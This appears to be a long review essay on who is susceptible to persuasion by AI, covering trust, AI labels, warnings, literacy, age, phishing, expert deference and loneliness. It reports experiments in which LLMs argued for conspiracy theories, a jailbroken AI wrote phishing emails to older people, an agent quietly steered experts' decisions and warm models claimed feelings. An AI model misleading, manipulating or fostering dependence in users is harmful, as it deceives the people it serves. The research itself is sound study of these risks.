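Even among people whose trust was one SD below average, the dialogue lowered belief by 10.7 points (95% credible interval 8.3 to 13.1). Deference to AI as an objective source doesn't easily explain this, because people who don't see AI as objective should then barely respond. Costello and colleagues conclude that trust may modestly increase the dialogue's effect but isn't necessary for it. The participants with low trust presumably found some of the evidence convincing in itself, or trusted the AI on facts despite their general doubts.

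Trust in AI is better supported as a moderator than most of those covered so far. Participants reported their trust before the conversation, and the Bayes factor was above 30, which is strong evidence for an interaction. The relationship did not differ detectably between the three experiments (p = .317), although they used models as different as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2.

The analysis was post hoc, and the study did not randomise trust. People who trust AI may also have more experience of using it, or may be readier to accept what they read from any source. A single question about "AI technologies" also can't distinguish confidence in an LLM's accuracy from general enthusiasm for technology.

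The LLM was also arguing for the truth in all three experiments, so the estimate doesn't show whether trust makes people equally receptive to falsehoods. But attitudes toward AI predicted the combined effect of LLMs arguing for and against conspiracy theories, and it would be surprising if trust contributed only to the effect of the arguments against them.

### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

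A single conversation can't show whether the same people keep changing their views. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations in spring 2025, as part of a project called Talk2AI. Each participant talked to one of four LLMs, assigned at random: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small model from Mistral. Each participant discussed the same subject all four weeks, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics.

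Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their position, then talked with the LLM for ten rounds. In the first three rounds, the website offered ready-made replies that challenged the LLM, for example by asking whether it was sure. After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they held their initial position, how much the conversation had changed their views, and how human the LLM had seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

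Carrillo and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict these answers from personal traits and features of the conversations. The table shows how much of the variation in each answer the model could predict.

| Answer after the conversation | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| How human the LLM seemed | 44% |
| Reported change of opinion | 34% |
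| Strength of initial position | 26% |
| Division of the €100 | 24% |

Trust in LLMs, measured with an eight-item questionnaire, was the strongest positive predictor of reported opinion change. People also reported more change if they were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking).

Trust was also strongly linked to reported opinion change in a regression model that accounted for repeated answers from the same person. The measured traits and conversation features explained 17% of the variation in reported change, and adding an average level for each person raised this to 55%. Some people therefore consistently reported more change than others, mostly for reasons the questionnaires didn't capture.

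The lower figure is probably the safer estimate of how much the measured traits explain. The random forest had data from up to four conversations per person. If it was trained on some of a person's conversations and tested on the others, it could score well partly by matching the person's combination of traits.

The paper's title claims considerably more than this design can show. To establish that LLMs persuade only susceptible people, an experiment would have to show that LLMs change one group's opinions but not another's. Carrillo and colleagues had no control group without the persuasive conversations, so they could not estimate the conversations' effect on anyone. In their models, reported change also increases gradually with trust, which doesn't divide people into those an LLM can persuade and those it can't.

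Participants also reported their own opinion change, so people who like AI may have overstated its influence, and agreeable people may have done so out of politeness. Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the answers as a measure of how influenced people felt, rather than of lasting change in belief.

Convictions were mostly stable. The typical shift from one session to the next was about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and people who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so. But participants didn't rate their conviction until after the first conversation, so the ratings can't be used to measure how far that conversation had already moved them. Stable ratings over the following weeks are consistent with either no persuasion or a large initial change that lasted.

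The personality results need a proper test before anyone relies on them. Participants answered only ten questions covering five personality traits, so their individual scores are imprecise. The finding on need for cognition also conflicts with experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people who scored high on this trait were the best at resisting an LLM. The two findings could both be true if people who enjoy thinking notice and report small changes in their views that others overlook.

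### Arguing with a machine

People may not challenge an AI's arguments even if they don't trust it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI.

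Participants who thought their partner was an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino suggests that arguing less matters because people who defend an opinion come up with new reasons to hold it.

The AI's advantage has little to do with trust. In pilot studies, people rated an AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said that its position was hard-coded or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. If people enjoy arguing partly because they might change someone's mind, then arguing with an AI seems pointless. In line with this, the AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI could be persuaded, when they had the explicit goal of persuading it, and when they read a message they couldn't answer.

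*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debunking dialogues work less well when believers think they are talking to a human. Of the 955 participants, 506 believed a conspiracy theory and 449 held another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o, introduced either as an AI or as an "expert", argued against the belief for two rounds. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The label made no significant difference, which suggests that the effect did not depend on trust in AI.

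The deception worked on many participants but not all. In the expert group, 45% later wrote something that clearly showed they thought they had talked to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest didn't write enough to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result also held when Boissin and colleagues counted all dropouts as unpersuaded.

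The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect of the label. Judging by the precision of its other estimates, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the labels only if the difference was at least 3 or 4 points, nearly half the average fall in belief.

A simple explanation also reconciles it with Tomaino's results. An ordinary participant with a view on exercise seems open to persuasion, but an expert who disagrees with a conspiracy theory probably doesn't. If people see little point in arguing with either an AI or an expert, they should argue with both to a similar extent. The transcripts fit this account, because both groups used argumentative connectives at similar rates. The AI group differed mainly in using a slightly narrower vocabulary.

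A later experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite of Tomaino's result. The participants were British and American adults who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. They talked to Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds, and some believed it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The table shows the average change in confidence among the 554 people in the final sample.

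| Conversation | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| About the pandemic theory, with an "AI" | −7.1 |
| About the pandemic theory, with a "human" | −12.9 |
| About experiences with the fire department | +0.8 |

Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better because people would find an AI more neutral and less threatening. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as clearly more neutral (d = 0.52, about half an SD), and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. A questionnaire measured counterarguing by asking participants whether they had looked for flaws and thought of objections, so it could also have picked up objections they never typed. Counterarguing did not differ significantly between the groups, though the estimate was higher with the AI label.

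Exclusions probably exaggerate the advantage of the human label. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who were told their partner was human but doubted it, about a third of those in that group who met the other criteria. These people may have been more suspicious in general, and nobody was removed from the AI group for the same reason. If those 87 had responded like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the gap between the labels would have shrunk from about 6 points to 4.

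The three sets of results make it unlikely that an AI label always helps or always hurts persuasion. Its effect probably depends on the topic and on whom the AI is compared with. People may have little reason to doubt an AI's motives in a discussion of exercise, while vaccine sceptics discussing the pandemic may suspect that a technology company's AI will repeat the official view. Attitudes toward LLMs may also have worsened between the experiments, as Ballot and colleagues suggest.

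### Trust that follows persuasion

Trust in AI can also result from the conversation itself. In the experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues measured trust before and after the LLM argued for or against the theory. With GPT-4o without safeguards, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the LLM promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it.

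Participants came to trust the AI slightly more when it misled them (p = .028 for the difference). They also rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. An LLM is more agreeable when it supports a suspicion a person already half holds than when it argues against it, which may explain part of the difference. There was no control group, so it isn't clear how much trust would have risen after any pleasant conversation with an AI.

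In principle, this could make people more persuadable each time they talk to an AI. If the extra trust had the same effect as the trust people already have before a debunking dialogue, a rise of 0.52 points would add about 1.1 points (0.52 × 2.13) to the effect of the next conversation. That increase is small, and nobody knows whether trust keeps rising over many conversations or soon levels off.

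The same process complicates studies that measure trust late or repeatedly. The Italian participants answered the trust questionnaire again before each weekly session, so from the second week on their answers could reflect how earlier conversations had gone. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, people who agreed with statements such as "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs" had changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). But they answered after the conversation, so people the AI had failed to persuade may have come to trust it less as a result.

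### Trust in the company

Few experiments have touched on trust in the company behind an AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison's comes closest. It tested two warnings about ChatGPT's political bias, and only the stronger one mentioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's head. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much suspicion of the company's leadership adds to a warning's effect.

The information about Altman in the strong warning added very little. Participants' agreement with their mistaken economic beliefs fell only 0.07 points less after the strong warning than after the mild one, which is less than the standard error of about 0.08. People who had already read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against them may not have needed another reason for doubt, so that information might matter more on its own.

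DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the warnings about bias had less effect on people who considered AI reliable. The strong warning cut persuasion by more than a quarter but lowered trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. People apparently doubted what ChatGPT told them about the economy without losing much of their confidence in AI overall.

Liu and colleagues found the reverse mismatch. Labeling an AI as Chinese lowered trust in its motives but did not measurably reduce how much it persuaded people. A company's motives may matter mainly when people can see how those motives would affect the AI's argument. Nobody seems to have measured people's trust in an AI's developer before a conversation and tested whether it predicts how much the AI persuades them.

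### Trust in governments, science and media

When an LLM argues about vaccines or the 11 September attacks, it repeats the findings of government agencies, scientists and journalists, so a listener has to trust both the AI and its sources. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI reports a health agency's findings faithfully, but only a 10% chance that the agency tells the truth. If the two are independent, the chance that both are reliable is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. By the earlier calculation, this person's belief should hardly move, despite their high trust in AI.

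Low trust in institutions could also make people easier to persuade. Someone who has stopped listening to doctors and newspapers may never have heard the evidence against a theory. They might also accept claims from an AI that they would reject from an official, but only if they see the AI as separate from the institutions it quotes.

No published experiment seems to have measured people's trust in institutions before an AI dialogue and tested whether the dialogue's effect depended on that trust. Costello and colleagues point to several studies in which LLMs addressed scepticism about climate change and vaccines, but an average effect among sceptics doesn't show whether people who distrust science respond differently from those who only doubt one claim.

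Institutional trust matters for the views people hold before an AI tries to persuade them. *From Vaccine Skepticism to Institutional Distrust*, a 2026 review, describes trust in science, governments and health authorities as among the strongest predictors of whether people get vaccinated. But such trust doesn't necessarily predict how easily they are persuaded. Two people may both refuse a vaccine, one out of distrust and the other out of fear of side effects, and respond equally to an AI that answers their objections.

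Many conspiracy theories accuse governments of lying, so people who believe them probably have below-average trust in institutions. But in both debunking experiments in *Just the Facts*, participants who named a conspiracy theory trusted generative AI about as much as those who named none. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that distrust of official accounts may not extend to AI, which would help explain why a dialogue with AI can still persuade these people.

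The experiment by Ballot and colleagues involved people who are even more likely to distrust health authorities. Talking to a partner openly identified as an AI lowered their confidence in the pandemic theory by 7.9 points relative to the control group, and 12% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with fewer than 1% of controls. This effect is smaller than in most of the general debunking experiments, as one would expect if distrust of institutions makes evidence less persuasive. But these beliefs also concern people's own health, and the experiment used a different model, so the comparison can't show that distrust was the reason.

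*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a vaccine chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for change. The chatbot improved participants' understanding of vaccines and their attitudes toward them but did not significantly reduce vaccine hesitancy. Distrust could be the obstacle, though some users complained that the conversations were long and repetitive.

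A chatbot may also affect trust in the institution that runs it. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) examined how people rated Florence, a World Health Organization (WHO) chatbot. People who found it competent and felt emotionally connected to it also saw the WHO as more committed to dialogue with the public, and those who saw the WHO that way were more willing to be vaccinated. These are correlations, and people who already trusted the WHO may simply have rated its chatbot higher.

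## Age, education, thinking style and AI literacy

Experiments with conversations give little sign that older people are easier to persuade than younger people, and in research on false news, older participants are better at telling true headlines from false ones. These findings cast doubt on part of the usual worry about manipulation by AI, which focuses on older people, people with little schooling and people who rarely use computers. However, the conversation experiments have hardly tested the people who use computers least.

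### Age and schooling

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested whether the effect of debunking dialogues varied with age. The dialogues lowered belief by about 13 points on average, and the effect was 0.4 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of age, about 14 years in this sample (95% confidence interval −3.3 to 2.5, p = .790). By that estimate, a dialogue lowers belief by less than a point more in a 27-year-old than in a 55-year-old. The confidence interval for that age gap runs from a reduction 6.5 points smaller in the older person to one 4.9 points larger, so a moderate age difference could still exist.

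The interaction with education came closer to statistical significance. The dialogue's effect was 2.6 points smaller for each additional SD of education (−5.3 to 0.1, p = .056). Taken at face value, the dialogue would lower belief by nearly 16 points in someone one SD below the average for education and by between 10 and 11 points in someone one SD above it. But the Bayes factors for age and education were both 0.30 or lower, so the data were at least three times as likely if there was no interaction as if there was one.

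If less educated people are easier for AI to persuade, it may be because they have fewer counterarguments. In the contests between AI and human persuaders, the AI's lead was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue. But *Train Yourself as an LLM*, which tested how people respond to an AI's requests and recommendations, found no sign of an education gap. Each step up the education scale was associated with 1.02 times the odds of going along with the AI (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.25).

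Older people were persuaded less in the Polish election study by Lin and colleagues, which is the one hint about age from the large political experiments. Only the 2025 British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are large enough to detect an age difference of one point, but their headline effects are for the whole sample and for people who initially disagreed, not by age or schooling.

Few of these participants were old, poorly educated or unused to technology. The 903 participants in the second experiment of *Just the Facts* had an average age of 41, so probably no more than a few dozen were over 70. 57% had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had signed up to a website for online studies. Costello and colleagues also excluded anyone who opened the survey on a phone, which removed 483 of the 2,082 people who started it. Americans who go online only by phone tend to have less money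 and less education. The null results therefore apply mainly to people who are comfortable typing to a chatbot on a computer, whatever their age.

### Fraudulent messages

Scammers imitate a bank or a charity to get a click or a payment, rather than making an argument. The recipient has to notice that something is wrong, and resistance to political arguments may not help them do that.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 18%. The experiment shows that such messages deceive some older adults, but it had no younger group, so it can't show that older adults are easier to deceive than anyone else. It also had no human-written emails for comparison.

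An earlier experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and others, 2024), found a much higher click rate among 101 people not selected by age. 54% clicked the link in a personalized AI-written email. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while 12% clicked the link in generic spam. The gap between 54% and 11% is not evidence about age, because the emails in the two experiments were so different.

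The evidence comparing age groups predates today's LLMs. Tian Lin, Natalie Ebner and colleagues (2019), in *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, sent simulated phishing emails to 100 younger and 58 older internet users over three weeks. Of these users, 43% clicked at least once, and older women were the most susceptible. Younger users grew more careful during the study, but older users did not. If the same holds for AI-written messages, older people could be more susceptible than younger people to fraud but not to argument.

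Older people can lose more when they are deceived, which is a reason to protect them even if they are no easier to deceive. Among Americans who report fraud to the Federal Trade Commission, people in their twenties are more likely than people in their seventies to say they lost money, but the older victims typically lose more.

### Open-minded thinking

Costello and colleagues measured actively open-minded thinking with six statements. Agreeing with statements such as one that ranks a person's own beliefs above the evidence against them lowers the score. Among 623 participants in the first of their 2024 experiments, the debunking effect was 3.7 points larger for each SD increase in open-minded thinking (95% credible interval 0.5 to 7.0). The dialogue lowered belief by 12.2 points in people one SD below the average, which implies a drop of nearly 20 points in people one SD above it.

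The evidence for an interaction is weaker than the p-value of .009 suggests. The Bayes factor was 1.09, so the data fit an interaction and no interaction about equally well. The questionnaire came after the conversation, which could have affected participants' answers, and about 22% of each group never answered it.

Even if the association is real, it doesn't show that open-minded people are vulnerable. Suppose two people believe a conspiracy theory because of the same document, and an AI shows both of them that the document is a forgery. One drops the theory and the other doesn't. The first is technically more susceptible, but has responded to a good reason. Open-minded people would be vulnerable if bad evidence also moved them more than it moves others.

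Reflection should help people spot flawed reasoning, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow, but not invented facts in an otherwise logical argument. A thoughtful person who can't check an invented document might reasonably give it nearly as much weight as a real one. Open-minded people could then be more vulnerable to fabrication than others, because they let evidence change their minds.

In 1983, John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and Katherine Morris ran part of the necessary test, without AI. They gave students either strong or weak arguments for the same proposal, and the quality of the arguments made more difference to students with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. A version with an LLM would first measure people's open-mindedness and then randomly assign them to sound arguments, visibly flawed arguments or arguments based on invented facts. If open-minded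 people changed their views more than others in all three groups, they would be responding to anything that looks like evidence.

Such a test is feasible. Suppose each standard deviation of open-mindedness adds 3.7 points to the effect of sound arguments and nothing to the effect of bad ones. Judging by the precision of the existing estimate, an experiment would need about 2,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is nearly five times as many people as Costello and colleagues had.

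Jones and colleagues and the Italian Talk2AI study reported conflicting results on need for cognition, so its effect on susceptibility remains unclear. Need for cognition also differs from open-mindedness, because someone who enjoys thinking can put that effort into rebuttals.

### Knowledge of how AI works

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, including the fact that someone can instruct them to persuade. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical. They attribute this to awe, because AI seems more magical to people who don't understand it.

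In the two-step account, low AI literacy appears to increase reception, because people who are more willing to use AI use it more and so meet more of its arguments. A survey of people's interest in AI can't show whether low literacy also makes them more likely to accept those arguments.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* changed people's AI literacy experimentally. In December 2025, 274 American adults either watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI or completed LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played the part of an LLM in training. The LLMimic group predicted the next word in a text, imitated model answers and chose the better of two replies. Some examples concerned manipulation, and participants also had to produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

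Each participant then dealt with an AI that asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money for no stated cause, or steered them toward a "featured" hotel. The tutorial lowered the odds of going along with the AI by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96, p = .045). If half of the untrained participants had complied, about 37% of the trained ones would have. The upper end of the interval is close to no effect. Participants knew the payments were imaginary, so they may have been freer with money than they would be in real life.

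The tutorial raised participants' scores on a ten-question literacy scale by a little over half an SD. For the scores to account for the lower compliance, people with higher scores would also have to be harder to persuade, and they weren't. The standardised coefficient from tutorial to literacy was 0.27, and the one from literacy to persuasion was −0.04 (p = .72). The effect that runs through literacy is the product of the two:

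0.27 × (−0.04) ≈ −0.01

Trust in AI didn't account for the effect either. Both groups trusted AI less after their lesson, by similar amounts.

One likely reason is that participants rated their own literacy. People feel more competent after finishing a tutorial, but that feeling may offer little protection. The individual questions support this reading. The tutorial clearly raised people's ratings of how well they understand, apply and program AI and handle data, but these skills have little to do with noticing a sales technique. The examples of manipulation may have protected people by making them more alert without changing how much they thought they knew.

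Chance could also explain this result. With so few participants, the coefficient from literacy to persuasion could plausibly be as strong as −0.26, which would be a modest protective effect. People who rated their AI expertise higher before the study were not clearly harder to persuade (odds ratio 0.90, 0.67 to 1.20), but that estimate is also imprecise.

### A short warning

A short notice may help protect people from AI persuasion without a tutorial. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a notice of fewer than 60 words in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. The notice explained that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced and may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, some participants also learned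 which position the AI would argue for.

| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in opinion change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy, GPT-4.1 (1,992 people) | General | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Fifteen political questions, Grok 4.5 (1,216 people) | General | 3.2 | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| Fifteen political questions, Grok 4.5 | General, plus the AI's position | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

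Orchinik and Rand combined the results and estimated that warnings cut belief change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Warnings that revealed the AI's position were not detectably more effective than general ones. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The warnings apparently made people more careful in this conversation without turning them against AI in general.

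The 48% is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the same results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points (0.7 to 3.4). The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point estimate is very imprecise. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the 8.4 points, because the AI nearly always argued against the participant's initial view. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion. There is good evidence that warnings work on political topics, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

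These experiments show that reminding people what LLMs can do makes them harder to persuade. They don't show that people who lacked this knowledge beforehand were the ones being persuaded, or that the reminder helped them most. A well-informed person may also need a reminder, just as people who can recognise false headlines often share them without checking.

The main worry about warnings is that they could also weaken accurate persuasion. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 conversations and wrong in 20, and each conversation moves someone by 10 points, a warning that halves every effect prevents 100 points of movement toward falsehoods and 400 toward the truth. Warnings would do more good than harm only if people applied them selectively, or if the errors were much more damaging than the missed corrections.

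Orchinik and Rand chose contested political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work. Results from other experiments are mixed. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings of partisan bias made ChatGPT less effective at correcting mistaken economic beliefs, but a general warning had no detectable effect.

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, telling believers that the AI would try to change their minds reduced the debunking effect by an estimated 1.8 points. The plausible range ran from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase, and a 48% cut, or about 5 points, would fall near the edge of it. A warning therefore probably weakens debunking less than it weakens political persuasion. But Costello and colleagues disclosed only the AI's aim, while Orchinik and Rand's notice also gave people a reason to doubt its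 information. Nobody has yet given the same warning to people hearing true arguments and people hearing false ones.

The tutorial raises the same problem, because it reduced compliance in all three situations, including the charity appeal. There were some signs of discernment among those who agreed to pay, as trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 versus $63 on average) and less to the AI that named no cause ($43 versus $61). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and the second comparison probably involves about a dozen people in each group.

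### Experts who follow the machine

General knowledge of AI may matter less than knowledge of the subject under discussion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested this assumption in October 2026.

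For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

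| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences between farms | Comparing changes over time |
| Farms to include | All members | Only enrolled farms |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

For each decision, the researchers tossed a virtual coin to determine which option the agent would favour. Participants didn't know about the coin. The agent had to argue honestly and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

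On the four analytical decisions, the experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is a share of decisions, though the summary above *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) gives it as a share of participants. People were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other. If the agent never pushed anyone toward the opposite choice, it determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the experts would have chosen the same option either way, and the coin flip that assigned the agent's option matched their choice half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points.

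The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .069). But the earlier choices shaped the result. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

The agent usually influenced participants before they had taken a position, rather than changing their minds. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, so the agent also changed existing positions. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along.

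When the experts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The same applies to research on susceptibility, since a study that relied on these experts' own accounts would have classed most of them as resistant.

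Deferring to the agent was defensible, because neither option was wrong and the agent seems to have improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, 55% of comparison analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The report also says that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, the study was unlikely to detect such differences, because it had only 50 participants and most of them followed the agent most of the time.

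The participants were also experts in the method but not in farming, though KIberblick notes that just under a third had at most two years' experience of data analysis. Someone who knew the cooperative's business might have had a firm view on whether to give large farms more weight. The study had no novice group, so it can't show whether expertise gave any protection.

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older experiment that compared experts with beginners. Researchers showed estate agents and students property listings whose prices they had altered. The altered prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement.

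Expertise does seem to help when an answer can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using an AI agent on the same data-science test. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's output. That kind of checking would not have helped much in the Anthropic study because, as KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for mistakes can't detect influence that doesn't involve any.

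## Loneliness, attachment and emotional distress

Lonely people appear on most lists of those AI could easily manipulate. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, places people who are lonely or have few social ties at the highest risk. It cites an EU-wide survey in which 13% of respondents had felt lonely most or all of the time over the previous four weeks. The claim about risk is plausible, but the analysis argues for it without testing it.

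AI may influence lonely people more because they talk to it more often, which gives it more chances to persuade them, or because each conversation has a larger effect on them. Nearly all the research concerns how much people use AI and how attached they become to it. Very little of it shows whether lonely people are more easily persuaded in a given conversation.

### Who turns to AI for company

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before an experiment. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of that third used a general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT rather than a companion app. Younger people were more likely to have used AI in these ways, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others.

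Users of companion apps seem to be lonelier than average. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a sample in which 90% were lonely, far more than in comparable groups of students. But *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion users, found no significant direct relationship between loneliness and session length. People who used the chatbots more did have fewer social contacts, either because they turned to chatbots for company or because the chatbots took time away from friends.

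AI use may also make people lonelier. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = .03), and the difference remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so one explanation is that people who can't ask ChatGPT for help ask a colleague or friend instead.

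Starting to use a chatbot doesn't necessarily make people lonelier. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika, a companion app, with people who played word games, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. A few weeks with an unfamiliar app may replace less human contact than an assistant that someone already uses all day.

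Longer studies are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human interaction. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, but only 439 responded to a second survey about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why the others dropped out.

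### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of attachment to AI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes.

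People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. The regression coefficient for daily use was 0.03 for loneliness, on a four-point scale, and 0.10 for dependence, on a five-point scale. Dependence, which means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it, was rare, with an average score of 1.45 after the first week.

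These are correlations, because participants chose how long to talk. A breakup during the month, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more talkative. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused the small average fall in loneliness.

The trial did not measure whether ChatGPT changed anyone's opinions or persuaded anyone to do something. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), its companion paper, lists the preregistered outcomes as loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but they reported that trust at the end of the month, so it could have been a result of their attachment.

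### Warm and cold models

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in warmth. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity while it writes to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship, while the coldest were formal and distant.

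Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, and half debated British policy. The table shows differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versus cold models | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
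| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warm models made people 6 points sadder that the week's conversations were over. Attachment was highest with moderately warm models and lower with very warm ones. At first people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A month with a warm model had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection combined.

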